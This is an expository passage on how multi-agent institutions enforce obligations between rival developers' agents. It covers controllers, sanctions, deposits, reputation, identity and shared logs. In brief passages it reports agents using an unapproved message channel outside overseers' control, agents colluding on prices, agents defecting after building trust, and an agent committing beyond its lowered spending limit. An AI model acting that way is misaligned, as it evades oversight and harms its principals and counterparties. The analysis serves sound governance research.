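*Law-Governed Interaction* (2000), by Naftaly Minsky and Victoria Ungureanu at Rutgers University, describes a system in which the enforcing software can perform some duties itself. As in AMELI, every agent has a component that handles its messages, here called a controller, but there is no scene manager. All controllers in a group apply the same program, called the law. Each controller decides using only the current event and a stored record about its own agent, which the agent cannot edit.

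One example is a database that could become overloaded. A regulator gives each client a budget of queries, which clients may transfer to one another. Suppose a client with a budget of 5 gives 2 queries to another client. The sender's controller checks that the budget is large enough, subtracts 2 and forwards the transfer, and the recipient's controller adds 2. If the transfer cannot reach the recipient, another rule returns the 2 queries to the sender. When a client submits a query, its controller deducts 1 from the budget and passes the query on, or ignores the query if the budget is empty. No central computer keeps a list of budgets.

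Controllers must also use the same law. Each one attaches a hash, a short code computed from the text of the law, to the messages it forwards. The receiving controller accepts a message only if the hash matches that of its own copy. This prevents two companies from unknowingly applying different rules about whether a file that arrives at exactly noon is late. The companies could still disagree about when noon was, because each controller uses its local clock.

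Minsky and Ungureanu add what they call an *enforced obligation*. A client that receives a budget must make a query within 10 seconds or give the budget back. When the budget arrives, the client's controller starts a timer, and each query restarts it. If the timer runs out, the controller sends the remaining budget to the regulator and sets the client's balance to zero, whether or not the client cooperates. Minsky and Ungureanu call this a sanction, although the controller is performing the duty in the client's place.

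The same method could enforce payment for the dataset. Suppose the buyer's controller holds a balance of 100 euros, and the law forbids the buyer's agent to spend it elsewhere. When the file arrives, the controller starts a 24-hour timer and delivers the file. If the buyer's agent pays in time, the controller forwards the money and cancels the timer. Otherwise, the controller sends the 100 euros when the timer runs out. The buyer's agent also can't deny that it received the file, because its controller handled the delivery. But the balance is a number in a record, so the seller benefits only if somebody will exchange it for real euros.

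Nobody has to join a group governed by such a law, but a service can pressure outsiders to join by accepting only messages sent under that law. If the database in the example does this, a client must accept the budget rules to get answers.

Minsky and Ungureanu left out a central coordinator partly for speed. They estimated how much each design, with or without a coordinator, would delay a message that takes 100 milliseconds to cross a wide-area network.

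| Arrangement | Estimated extra delay |
|---|---|
| A controller on each agent's own machine | About 2 milliseconds |
| One central coordinator | About 102 milliseconds |
| Separate controllers on distant machines | About 202 milliseconds |

A central coordinator that needs 2 milliseconds per message can handle only 500 messages a second for the whole group. With a controller for each member and traffic spread evenly, a group of 100 could exchange about 50,000 messages a second. These figures assume that a controller needs 1 millisecond to process an event, but the prototype needed about 3.5, and the computers are long out of date. Even so, the estimates show a conflict between speed and security, because the fastest arrangement puts the controller on a machine that belongs to the company it is supposed to restrain. Minsky and Ungureanu advise against this where the company might tamper with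 the controller.

A controller also has little information about other agents. Suppose a marketplace forbids a parent company and its subsidiary from both submitting sealed bids in the same auction. Each controller receives only its own client's bid, so it cannot detect the violation. AMELI's scene manager could enforce the rule because it receives both bids. García-Camino (2010), in *Normative Regulation of Open Multi-agent Systems*, argues that controllers would need copies of the records of every agent involved, which he considers unworkable in a large system. Minsky and Ungureanu show that their system can enforce any rule that a central coordinator could by routing messages to a coordinating agent, but for those rules the coordinating agent can again become a bottleneck.

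### Adding deadlines and complaints

García-Camino found a similar weakness in AMELI's governors. They run the rules about obligations, but each governor has access only to its own agent's messages, while the scene manager has access to everything in its scene. An earlier design by Esteva used a single rule engine for the whole institution, which García-Camino thought could become overloaded.

His own first extension nevertheless used a central engine, which he added to AMELI as a service. It gave norms deadlines and let the institution record violations. In one example, a store manager must deliver an item within 15 days of payment. When the payment message appears, the engine schedules a check for the end of that period. If no delivery message has appeared by then, the engine records a violation, and another rule can deduct credit from the agent. In a separate example, an agent that misses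 a delivery date loses ten units of credit. The extension therefore supplies the deadline and the penalty that the 2004 design lacked, at least for agents with credit in the institution.

García-Camino later proposed spreading the rule engines over several levels, partly so that an event in one scene could create obligations in another without one engine processing everything. For instance, winning an auction could oblige a supplier to deliver copper in a separate delivery scene.

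Even a central engine can detect only what agents do inside the institution. In *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, Criado, Argente and colleagues describe the resulting problem in mWater, a simulated market for water rights in Spain that they built with AMELI. Under national rules, the parties to a transfer had to register it within 15 days and wait for approval, but under local rules they could choose whether to start registration.

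In one example, water user A sells a right to B, and neither registers the sale. A then sells the same right to C for an overlapping period. C registers the purchase and receives approval, but finds no water to draw because B is already using it. The governors let no forbidden message through, but A and B still broke the national rule by not entering the registration scene, which AMELI cannot force them to do.

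A stricter design might have prevented the second sale by locking the right as soon as A and B agreed on the first. Criado and colleagues deliberately left this gap open because it existed in the Spanish practice they wanted to simulate. Locking would help only with sales made through the market, because the institution would have no record of a deal that A and B made by telephone.

Criado and colleagues instead added scenes for complaints. Nobody in the institution detects the breach until C finds the water missing and complains. C can then negotiate with the others, with or without a mediator, or go to arbitration, where a jury examines the agreements and can punish A and B. The jury must be able to summon A, who has already been paid twice, so every agent needs a unique identity.

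## What can an institution do after an obligation is broken?

Suppose the marketplace has not locked the buyer's payment for the dataset in advance, and at noon on Wednesday its monitor detects that the buyer has not paid. Detecting the breach does not compensate the seller, who has spent 60 euros on cleaning the data. The institution still has to determine who is responsible for the breach, judge whether they had an excuse, impose a sanction and repair the damage.

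Detecting the missed payment was easy here, because it took only a clock and a log with no payment in it. Attribution is harder, because the log would look the same whether the buyer's agent never ordered the transfer or ordered it on Tuesday and the bank lost it. To judge the case, someone has to apply the terms to the facts, for example by deciding whether a bank failure excuses a late payment. A sanction then takes something from the buyer, while repair gives the seller what it should have had. An institution can do one without the other. If the marketplace keeps the buyer's 60-euro deposit as a fine, the buyer loses money but the seller is no better off.

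*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a process with five software roles. A detector notices actions that the rules cover. An evaluator decides whether an action broke a rule and chooses a sanction, taking past cases into account. An executor applies the sanction, a controller checks whether it had any effect, and a legislator revises the rules and penalties. Without the controller and legislator, an institution could keep imposing a fine that has no effect. None of the five roles compensates the victim, so a designer would have to write compensation into the rules.

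Yan and colleagues also let circumstances cancel a sanction. In their example, an agent called Alice is fined if it doesn't complete a task within three seconds, unless the record shows that it has an emergency. The marketplace could treat a bank failure likewise. But the buyer's agent would then have a reason to invent bank failures, so the report should come from the bank.

### What the debtor must do and what others may do

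An institution can respond to a breach by giving the violator a new duty to make up for it, such as paying a fine, or by giving others a new power over the violator, such as the power to lower its rating. In *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, Fornara and Colombetti (2008) attach both to a norm, calling the first an *a-sanction* (active sanction) and the second a *p-sanction* (passive sanction).

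Fornara and Colombetti also let a commitment change state after it is violated. It becomes *extinguished* if the debtor performs the a-sanction in time and *irrecoverable* otherwise.

Suppose the marketplace requires a late buyer to pay 110 euros by Friday noon, and authorises itself to lower that buyer's rating. If the buyer pays the 110 euros on Thursday, it extinguishes the violation. If it has paid nothing by Friday noon, the commitment becomes irrecoverable. The marketplace may lower the rating in either case, because its authority to do so began with the violation. The commitment's state doesn't depend on whether the marketplace lowers the rating, because the buyer is not responsible for the marketplace's failure to punish it.

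The designer has to choose the a-sanction carefully. If a buyer could extinguish the violation by paying a 60-euro fine instead of the dataset's 100-euro price, it would save 40 euros by defaulting.

Fornara and Colombetti give the example of an auction with falling prices. If nobody accepts the current price, the auctioneer must announce a lower one within a set number of seconds. An auctioneer that fails to do so must pay a fine, and the auction software may reduce the auctioneer's reputation and announce the lower price itself so that the auction can continue. If a seller in the dataset marketplace doesn't deliver, the marketplace can't repair the damage this way unless it can clean the data itself.

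Lopes Cardoso (2010), in *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, tested similar rules in the institution he developed with Eugénio Oliveira. In its standard contract of sale, a buyer that misses the payment deadline automatically owes 10% interest on top of the price. In one test, a buyer that paid late for ten desks at 20 each had to pay the price of 200 and interest of 20 before the contract ended. A late seller faces no consequence until the buyer denounces it, which ends the contract. Lopes Cardoso leaves this choice to the buyer, who may prefer late desks to no desks.

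These rules work poorly against a debtor that refuses to pay. A buyer that would not pay 100 euros is unlikely to pay 110. Lopes Cardoso acknowledges that his software attaches no further duty to unpaid interest, though it reports defaults to a reputation service. The institution eventually needs a sanction it can impose without the debtor's help.

### Comparing the sanctions

| Sanction | What the buyer loses | What the institution needs | Main weakness |
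|---|---|---|---|
| Fine demanded after the breach | Money, if it pays | A debtor that cooperates, or a court | A buyer that refused to pay the price can refuse the fine |
| Forfeited deposit | Money it has already handed over | Control of the deposit | Agents without spare money cannot trade |
| Lower reputation | Good terms and future orders | Other agents that read the rating and act on it | The buyer can start again under a new name |
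| Expulsion | All future trade in the marketplace | A way to recognise the buyer if it returns | A buyer that was leaving anyway loses nothing |
| Graduated sanctions | Little at first, then its access | A lasting count of offences | The first default costs little, however large it is |

Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, in *Modeling Agent Institutions*, distinguish direct material sanctions, which impose an immediate penalty, from indirect social sanctions, which have a longer-lasting effect. They consider material sanctions the better choice when agents cannot use information about reputation.

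There is some evidence that ratings affect human traders. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two studies of the auction site eBay in which negative comments lowered selling prices, at least for some kinds of goods, while positive comments had no clear effect. The paper also describes a buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to leave a negative comment. The seller evidently cared about its rating, but if the buyer agreed, later customers never heard about the mix-up.

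The idea of graduated sanctions comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that successfully managed shared resources such as fisheries and forests. *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) expresses six of her eight principles in the event calculus, the logic behind the commitment monitors described earlier. In the paper's model, agents draw on a common pool, such as a reservoir, and each may take only what the institution allocates. Some agents also monitor the others and report any that take more.

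After a first offence, the head of the institution can suspend an agent's power to demand resources. The head can lift the suspension, but the offence stays on the record, so the next one counts as the second. After a second offence, the institution may expel the agent, though in one version only if the members vote for it. Pitt and colleagues report that the principles helped simulated institutions to last and to keep their members. They also found that the burden of running these rules has to be weighed against how the members behave.

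A mild first penalty suits agents that make honest mistakes, as language models do. But in this model every offence counts the same, whether an agent takes slightly too much or empties the reservoir. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) quotes Ostrom's own wording, in which the penalty depends on the seriousness and context of the offence. If the marketplace only counted offences, a buyer could pay for fifty small orders, default on a very large one, and receive only the mild first penalty.

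### How large the loss must be

Let G be the buyer's gain from a breach, q the probability that the institution detects it, D the deposit, and F the value of the future trade that the buyer would lose. A buyer that pays gives up G but keeps D and F. A buyer that defaults keeps G, but keeps D and F only if the institution misses the breach. Paying is at least as good as defaulting when

```
D + F  ≥  G + (1 − q) × (D + F)
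```

which simplifies to

```
q × (D + F)  ≥  G
```

The expected loss must at least equal the gain. This assumes that the buyer cares only about the average outcome and that nobody makes it pay the price after detection. Yan and colleagues describe earlier work in which simulated agents make a similar comparison, weighting the loss from a sanction by the chance of detection.

To apply the condition to the dataset order, suppose the buyer would gain 100 euros by not paying, the marketplace detects 80% of breaches, and the buyer expects future trade there to be worth 90 euros.

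| Situation | Loss if detected | Expected loss | Better choice for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit of 60, expulsion is permanent | 60 + 90 = 150 | 120 | Pay |
| Deposit of 60, a new identity costs 10 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 56 | Default |
| Deposit of 115, a new identity costs 10 | 115 + 10 = 125 | 100 | Either |

False accusations weaken deterrence because even a buyer that pays can lose its deposit. If e is the chance that the marketplace wrongly punishes a buyer that has paid, the condition becomes (q − e) × (D + F) ≥ G. With permanent expulsion, a 10% error rate lowers the left side from 120 to 105 euros, and paying is still the buyer's better choice. At 20% it falls to 90, and defaulting becomes the better choice. A monitor could cause such errors by treating every payment missing from its log as unpaid, so careful attribution gives buyers more reason to pay.

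The same reasoning shows how good a quality check has to be. Suppose the marketplace locks the price until the file passes a check, and the seller has deposited 20 euros. A seller that sends uncleaned data saves 60 euros, but if the check catches it, the seller loses the price and the deposit, a total of 120 euros. To deter a seller that does not care about future trade, the check therefore has to catch at least half of all bad files. Without the deposit, it would have to catch at least 60%.

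### What a new identity changes

Expulsion costs the buyer 90 euros only if the buyer cannot come back. If it can open a new account for 10 euros, it loses only that amount, and its expected loss falls from 120 euros to 56. To deter a breach, the marketplace would then need a deposit of at least 115 euros, which is more than the dataset's price of 100 euros. A buyer that can pay that deposit could instead give the marketplace the price of the dataset to lock. Locking the price prevents the breach, requires less money from the buyer up front, and doesn't depend on detection.

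Friedman and Resnick analyse this problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players meet in random pairs. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. If one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of every name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers take their place.

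If nobody can change names, everyone can cooperate in every round as long as α is at most one half. The rule is to cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A defector immediately gains 1 point. In the next round, if it is still playing (probability 1 − α), it gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if 2 × (1 − α) ≥ 1. This has the same form as the deterrence condition, with the chance of still playing replacing the chance of detection.

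Free name changes undo this arrangement. A player can defect, take a new name, and receive the same friendly treatment as any newcomer in the next round. The players could threaten to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone defects, but then one malicious player or one typing mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium achieves significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players until they have built up a good record. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, which is the social cost in the paper's title.

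In the dataset example, the dues would have to add 55 euros to the 10-euro cost of a new identity. The marketplace could charge new buyers an extra 5.50 euros on each of their first ten orders. A higher deposit for newcomers would not have the same effect, because a newcomer that behaves well gets its deposit back.

Friedman and Resnick also discuss entry fees, which would let established players trust newcomers immediately. But fees exclude people who expect to gain little. If the marketplace charged 65 euros for an account, a buyer that wanted only this dataset would stay away, because it gains just 50 euros from the order.

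They also propose a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An issuer gives each person only one name for a particular marketplace or forum, without revealing who the person is. Expulsion is then permanent even though the members stay anonymous. For AI agents, the issuer would have to tie the identifier to the principal, because a company can start a thousand agents in an afternoon. It would also have to decide whether a company and its subsidiaries count as one principal.

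### Fines that adjust themselves

A marketplace rarely knows how much a buyer values future trade, so it cannot calculate the right penalty in advance. Lopes Cardoso's institution adjusts the fine by trial and error, raising it when too many agents break their obligations and lowering it slowly when few do. He simulated this with 10,000 agents over 1,000 rounds.

The agents could sign contracts made up of linked obligations. Keeping an obligation cost the debtor 10 and gave the creditor 12. Fines began at zero. After each round, the institution raised the fine for an obligation by 0.1 if breaches exceeded a tolerated number and otherwise lowered it by 0.01. Lopes Cardoso's formula set that number at about 10% of the agents when all 10,000 faced the same obligation, and about 25% when only 100 did.

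Two traits, each between 0 and 1, determined how an agent behaved. Risk tolerance R limited the fines it would accept when signing a contract. Social awareness S determined how much profit it would give up to keep an obligation.

```
sign    if  highest fine        ≤  10 × R / (1 − R)
fulfil  if  profit from breach  ≤  10 × S / (1 − S)
```

An agent with a risk tolerance of 0.5, for example, accepted fines of up to 10.

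When both traits were spread evenly across the population, fines rose until breaches fell to the tolerated level, then stayed roughly constant. Populations with more social awareness needed lower fines.

One contract had two main duties, each with a fallback duty that applied if the debtor broke it. Agents that planned ahead broke even the first main duty, because they expected their partners to break the next one. Once the fines for breaking the fallback duties were high enough, the agents kept both main duties, and the fines for breaking those fell to zero before round 400. If this carries over to the marketplace, the institution should reserve its heaviest penalty for a buyer that refuses to pay even the price plus interest, and a light penalty could be enough for a buyer that only pays late.

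The method failed when most agents had values near 0.1 for both traits. Few agents signed contracts, and those that did tended to break them. In the simplest of the thesis's decision rules, an agent compares the cost of a duty with the fine. Under this rule, an agent with both traits at 0.1 signs a contract only if the fine is at most 1.1, but performs a duty that costs 10 only if the fine is at least 8.9, so no fine can make it both sign such a contract and keep it.

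Fornara and colleagues argue that heavier sanctions make contracting riskier. Lopes Cardoso assumes that agents deposit money for fines when they enter the institution, and notes that higher fines require larger deposits, which some agents cannot afford.

His simulation also assumes that the institution detects every breach and that enforcement costs nothing. If half the breaches went unnoticed, an institution that adjusts its own fines would count them as compliance and might lower the fine when it should raise it. The agents' partners also always keep their obligations, which makes the setting more favorable than a real market.

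### Who pays for punishment

Someone has to notice a breach, collect evidence and decide the case. If a complaint costs a seller 30 euros in staff time, it is worth making over a 100-euro debt but not over a 20-euro one. Much of the benefit also goes to other sellers, who learn to avoid the buyer, so each seller would prefer that someone else complain. Fear of retaliation also discourages complaints. According to Friedman and Resnick, eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative comments when a trader deserved them, because users apparently held back for fear of getting one in return.

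The marketplace can give the forfeited deposit to the victim, which encourages complaints and repairs some of the damage, but also gives sellers a reason to make false accusations. If the operator keeps the deposit instead, it gains from finding breaches that did not happen. Whoever receives the money should therefore not judge the case.

An institution can also oblige someone to punish. Fornara and Colombetti distinguish this duty from permission to punish, and suggest imposing it when the interaction cannot continue without the sanction. The punisher may neglect this duty, so the institution needs a sanction for that too. In the example from Yan and colleagues, an agent called Bob has two seconds to collect Alice's fine, and the penalty for failing is removal from the system. But whoever has to remove Bob could also neglect that duty. To end this chain, Fornara and Colombetti assign the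 final sanction to the institution's own software, which follows rules its designers fixed beforehand and has no discretion, so the agents have to trust whoever runs it.

### Whether a sanction deters the agent or its principal

Fornara and Colombetti assume that agents can reason about sanctions, and Lopes Cardoso assumes that they prefer not to be fined. An agent can meet both assumptions without feeling a loss. If it protects its principal's money and can calculate an expected loss, it will pay for the dataset when it expects to lose 120 euros by not paying and gain only 100. A language-model agent may not make that comparison, for instance because it has never read the marketplace's rules.

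In that case only the principal can respond to the sanction. The same is true of mistakes, since an agent does not choose to make them. Suppose a seller's agent sends a faulty file in 5% of its orders and the marketplace catches half of these. The seller loses the 100-euro price and the 20-euro deposit each time, which averages 3 euros per order across all its orders. If a check costing 2 euros per order could prevent the faults, the seller would save money by adding it. But the seller has to know about the losses, so the marketplace should notify it as well as its agent.

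A developer could instead train an agent to keep its promises whether or not it faces a sanction. Lopes Cardoso discusses research on agents that internalise norms like this. Some researchers argue that such agents comply more reliably because they do not depend on outside enforcement. Others think the effect lasts only if some external sanctions remain. In a market with agents from many developers, a seller cannot check how the buyer's agent was trained.

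Suspending or expelling an agent protects others even if the agent cannot reason about sanctions, because it can no longer place orders and then default on them. If a buyer's agent keeps failing to pay because of a software fault, suspending it until someone fixes the fault does more good than repeated fines. This works only if the buyer cannot put the same faulty agent back on the marketplace under a new name.

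## What must be true for enforcement to work between agents of rival developers?

A 20-euro deposit deters the seller from sending a bad file only if the marketplace can detect the bad file, knows what the contract required and judges the case honestly. Expelling the seller helps only if the marketplace recognises the seller when it returns. When the two agents come from competing developers, enforcement depends on six such conditions.

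| Condition | Meaning | Designs that depend on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Every action covered by the rules passes through the institution's check | AMELI's governors, controllers beside each agent, checks on commands to equipment |
| An accurate shared record | All parties rely on one correct history of events | Commitment monitors, automatic fines |
| An agreed meaning of terms | Both sides read words such as "delivered" in the same way | Every design, above all those that act without a human judge |
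| Lasting identity | A party cannot shed its history by changing its name | Reputation, expulsion, graduated sanctions |
| Something to forfeit | The debtor can lose at least as much as it would gain from a breach | Deposits, fines, reputation |
| A neutral and competent operator | Whoever runs the machinery favours nobody and makes few mistakes | Every design with an operator |

Some designs don't need everything on this list. If the marketplace locks the buyer's 100 euros before the seller starts work, it can collect payment even from a buyer with no reputation, no other assets and a name registered that morning. The marketplace still needs control of the account, a correct report of the delivery and an operator that doesn't keep the money.

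### Who can act at each tier

The conditions for enforcement are harder to meet when nobody governs both agents. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia sorted deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Common governance | Basis of trust | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | That organisation |
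| Federated | Several organisations accept one framework | The framework mediates | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for what passes between them |
| Open | None, apart from standards that some participants adopt voluntarily | Each side verifies the other or does without trust | Each organisation for its own agents; everything else needs collective action |

The dataset marketplace belongs to the federated tier. A framework in this tier combines an agreement between the companies, covering matters such as liability and disputes, with shared technical systems such as message formats, identity checks and monitoring. Reid and colleagues argue that the agreement has to make some safeguards compulsory. For example, if sellers' agents collude on prices, the sellers profit because customers pay more, so the sellers have little reason to monitor their agents voluntarily.

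A company can leave the singular tier without noticing. Suppose a data seller builds a chat service for human customers and controls everything behind it. Once a customer sends an agent to place an order, the system includes an agent the seller does not control.

Reid and colleagues advise companies in the open tier to treat every counterparty as potentially hostile. A company can limit its agent to a narrow task, or give it more freedom and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The second option requires shared systems that are still largely immature.

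Reid and colleagues do not examine cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, which is an important gap when the agents belong to rivals. The controls in their framework mainly help companies that want to keep the rules but can't fully control their agents. But the institution also has to assume that some buyers' managers will decide not to pay.

### Complete mediation

For a filter to enforce rules on messages, every message must pass through it. AMELI meets this condition inside the institution, because each outside agent can communicate there only through its own governor. But as d'Inverno and colleagues point out, agents exist independently of the institution, which filters only what they attempt within it. The water market would have no record of a deal made by telephone. Similarly, the dataset marketplace could not enforce an order that the two agents arranged by email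 to avoid its fee.

Someone can also trick an agent into leaving the governed channels. In the cases Reid and colleagues describe, a counterparty sends a link or proposes a different way to communicate, and the agent moves to a service that its own company does not control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had used an unapproved message channel. A marketplace has less control over its participants than OpenAI had over those agents, because each participant runs on machines that its own company chose.

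Even a filter that receives every message can miss an agreement. Two sellers' agents can coordinate by watching each other's prices, if each learns that the other will match a price cut and follow a price rise. Every bid would still be valid. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the competitors adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit way to communicate. These algorithms were not language models, but the same pattern could arise among language models.

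A marketplace can reduce the problem by controlling the money and goods rather than every conversation. If it holds the 100 euros and releases them only for a registered delivery, the agents cannot redirect the payment by email. It can also look for prices that move together across supposedly independent sellers. Each company can restrict its own agent to a list of approved services, but a company that wants to trade secretly will not.

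### An accurate shared record

Suppose the seller's log shows that a complete file left at 11:00, and the buyer's log shows that a damaged file arrived at 11:01. One company may be lying, or the file may have been damaged on the way. If one company owned both agents, its engineers could inspect both systems, but here neither company can inspect the other's.

Reid and colleagues call this condition *cross-organisational opacity*. A company cannot examine the design, settings or current state of another company's agent. Each company also keeps its own logs, identity records and monitoring tools, and these do not work together unless somebody connects them. Without that connection, nobody can reconstruct a failure that began at one company and caused damage at another, detect patterns across many companies, or test the whole system before trade begins.

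The quality of the record affects how an institution can enforce its rules. d'Inverno and colleagues explain that if an institution can observe every violation and enforces its rules centrally, it can attach consequences to violations automatically. If it observes only some violations, it needs agents to enforce the rules, and perhaps a fair procedure for assigning blame and repairing damage. An automatic fine for the damaged file would fall on whichever company appeared responsible in the log, even if another was at fault.

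Reid and colleagues propose a shared log to which each company contributes a digitally signed record of its own agents' actions. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a given digital signature, but anyone can check it. The log should also reveal any later alteration. If the seller signs a record on Tuesday saying that it sent the file at 11:00, and on Thursday claims that it sent the file at 10:00, others can use the record to refute the claim.

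However, Reid and colleagues acknowledge that a signature does not prove that the signed statement is true. The marketplace could narrow the dispute by passing the file through its own server and recording the file's hash on arrival and departure. If the arrival hash matched the one the seller had signed, that would show that the seller sent the file it claimed to send, but not whether it had removed the duplicates.

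Rivals may also refuse to share their logs because these contain commercial secrets. A competing developer could learn from a log of the buyer's orders which data the buyer is collecting and how much it pays. Cryptographic methods can let an agent prove a limited claim, such as that it has enough money, without revealing its balance. But agents also disclose information through their behaviour. Reid and colleagues note that a counterparty can draw conclusions from a pattern of refusals and concessions, even if no single message reveals anything.

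The institution's own figures can be wrong too. In the formal model of d'Inverno and colleagues, a buyer's credit is one of the values that change during an auction, but they treat keeping such values correct automatically as outside the scope of their work. An auction house that accepts bids based on a wrong balance may sell fish to a buyer that cannot pay.

### An agreed meaning of terms

d'Inverno and colleagues require the participants to share a language for the goods and actions they deal in, and the terms have to correspond to things in the world. They allow for the possibility that the agents negotiate this language, but it must be meaningful to everyone.

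Common message formats do not guarantee that two agents mean the same thing by a term. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of labels that two organisations can use differently. In the dataset order, the buyer's developer might take the deadline as the time by which the whole file must arrive, while the seller's developer takes it as the time by which the upload must start. Suppose the deadline is noon on Tuesday and a 40-minute upload starts at 11:45. It ends at 12:25, so the seller is on time by its own reading and 25 minutes late by the buyer's. Each message has the correct format, and neither agent detects a problem until the buyer refuses to pay.

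A hostile agent can exploit a difference in how two agents interpret a word. For example, a seller's agent that learns how the buyer's agent interprets "cleaned" could offer a file that meets only a weaker definition.

The companies can reduce misunderstandings by agreeing on definitions in advance and testing their agents together. Before an order becomes binding, both agents can send the marketplace a structured statement of its terms. This works best if the statement says what each term requires in practice, such as "the last byte must arrive by 12:00", because two agents can both use the word "deadline" and still disagree about what it means. The agreement should name someone whose interpretation is final. Otherwise each company can insist that its agent acted correctly.

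Competing developers will care how terms are defined. For example, counting delivery from the start of an upload favours sellers with slow connections, while counting it from the end favours buyers. Developers may also adopt different technical standards, or implement the same standard differently. Reid and colleagues warn that these differences could prevent agents built with different vendors' tools from using the same institution.

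### Actions that nobody can take back

Misunderstandings do more harm between companies because neither side can reverse a transaction alone. Reid and colleagues call this *cross-boundary irreversibility*. After an agent makes a binding commitment or sends data to another organisation, its principal needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or a court to undo this. All of these take far longer than the transaction did.

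They illustrate the problem with a procurement agent buying server hardware. Its principal authorises it to spend up to 20,000 dollars, but realises during several days of negotiation that the limit should have been 10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Within one company, an employee could cancel the transaction. Here the practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute procedure, and the seller did nothing wrong.

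The buyer's agent could have prevented this by checking its limit again just before committing. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period, during which either principal can intervene before the transaction is final. If the buyer in the dataset order could cancel for an hour after delivery, it could copy the file and then cancel. If the hour started at acceptance instead, the buyer could cancel only before it had the file, but the seller should wait until the hour was over before spending 60 euros on cleaning.

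### Lasting identity

In a single marketplace, the operator can issue lasting names. Between marketplaces and on the open web, it is unclear who should.

According to Reid and colleagues, a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to agents it doesn't control. An agent that somebody runs on their own computer has no comparable issuer. The basic cryptographic standards exist, but agents do not yet have a widely trusted issuer like Let's Encrypt, the organisation that solved a similar problem for websites by providing free, automated certificates for secure connections.

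Rivalry makes it harder to choose who should issue agents' names. If each developer issued names for its own agents, it could give an expelled agent a new name and vouch for it. If one large developer issued names for everyone, it could refuse them to a competitor. A joint standards body would avoid both problems, though Reid and colleagues suggest it might need government funding.

The issuer would also have to withdraw names. Once many parties have accepted a credential, there may be no central service that can tell them all it is no longer valid. Current systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

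A party can use many names to gain trust as well as to escape punishment. In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as several independent ones. A dishonest seller could register accounts A, B and C, have them buy from its account D, and give D excellent ratings. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A large number of recommendations may therefore come from very few people. Most of the accounts were not necessarily fraudulent, since one person can honestly run many agents.

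If each name is linked to a verified principal, the marketplace can count all ratings from one principal as a single rating and expel all of its agents together. But the link doesn't show whether the principal has changed the agent behind a name, so a seller could earn a good rating with one model and then switch to a cheaper one. Attestation, which is hardware-backed evidence of which program a remote machine is running, could reveal the switch.

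### Something to forfeit

An agent's good record does not protect its partners from a single very profitable breach. Reid and colleagues describe agents that build trust and then defect when the stakes are highest.

A buyer with a 60-euro deposit and future trade worth 90 euros would gain from defaulting on a 5,000-euro order placed on credit. A marketplace can prevent this by limiting each buyer's unpaid orders to the amount the buyer would lose by defaulting, or by holding the payment for larger orders in escrow.

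A rival can also benefit from a breach in ways the marketplace does not know about. The risk of losing 120 euros may deter a seller that only wants to save the 60-euro cost of cleaning. But a seller whose developer competes with the buyer might gain 5,000 euros by planting subtle errors that delay the buyer's product, and the same risk will not deter it. The marketplace cannot calculate the right deposit without knowing about this motive, so it would have to rely more on testing the data.

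An agent has reason to protect its reputation only if other agents receive accurate reports about it. Reid and colleagues note that language models give too much weight to praise when they summarise reports about others. They argue that a reputation system therefore has to reward negative reports, as well as resist Sybil attacks. They knew of no deployed system that did both.

An operator may also be reluctant to use its strongest sanction, expulsion, against a large participant. If one developer's agents bring in half of a marketplace's fees, expelling them could hurt the marketplace more than the developer. A contract can make the company behind an agent liable for the agent's debts. This gives the seller a claim on assets outside the marketplace, but the seller may have to go to court to collect.

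### A neutral and competent operator

AMELI shows that an institution can deal thoroughly with distrust among its participants and still depend on trust in its operator. Esteva and colleagues criticise earlier research for assuming well-behaved agents and reliable infrastructure. They built AMELI for self-interested agents written by different people, and expected some to break the rules or even commit fraud.

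Esteva and colleagues describe AMELI as a cooperative system in which governors and managers share information and work together. These components rely on a communication layer that provides a "reliable and orderly transport service". Outside agents can reach only their own governors, which protects the rest of the system, but AMELI has no component that protects those agents from the system itself.

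If a competing developer ran AMELI, it could cheat in several ways. It could use the institution manager to refuse entry to a rival's agent. It could also use the scene manager to hold back a rival's bid until the time limit expired, and the log would then show no bid from that agent. Using separate computers would not help if the same company controlled all of them. If each developer instead ran the governor for its own agent, the developer could tamper with that governor, as Minsky and Ungureanu warn.

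An honest operator can also make mistakes. d'Inverno and colleagues describe an auction whose designer specifies where the auctioneer enters but forgets to specify where it may leave. ISLANDER, the editor for designing such institutions, checks for some errors of this kind. But in 2012 no automatic method could prove that an institution designed with these tools satisfied every property of the formal model. A mistake in the marketplace's payment rule would affect every order until somebody noticed it.

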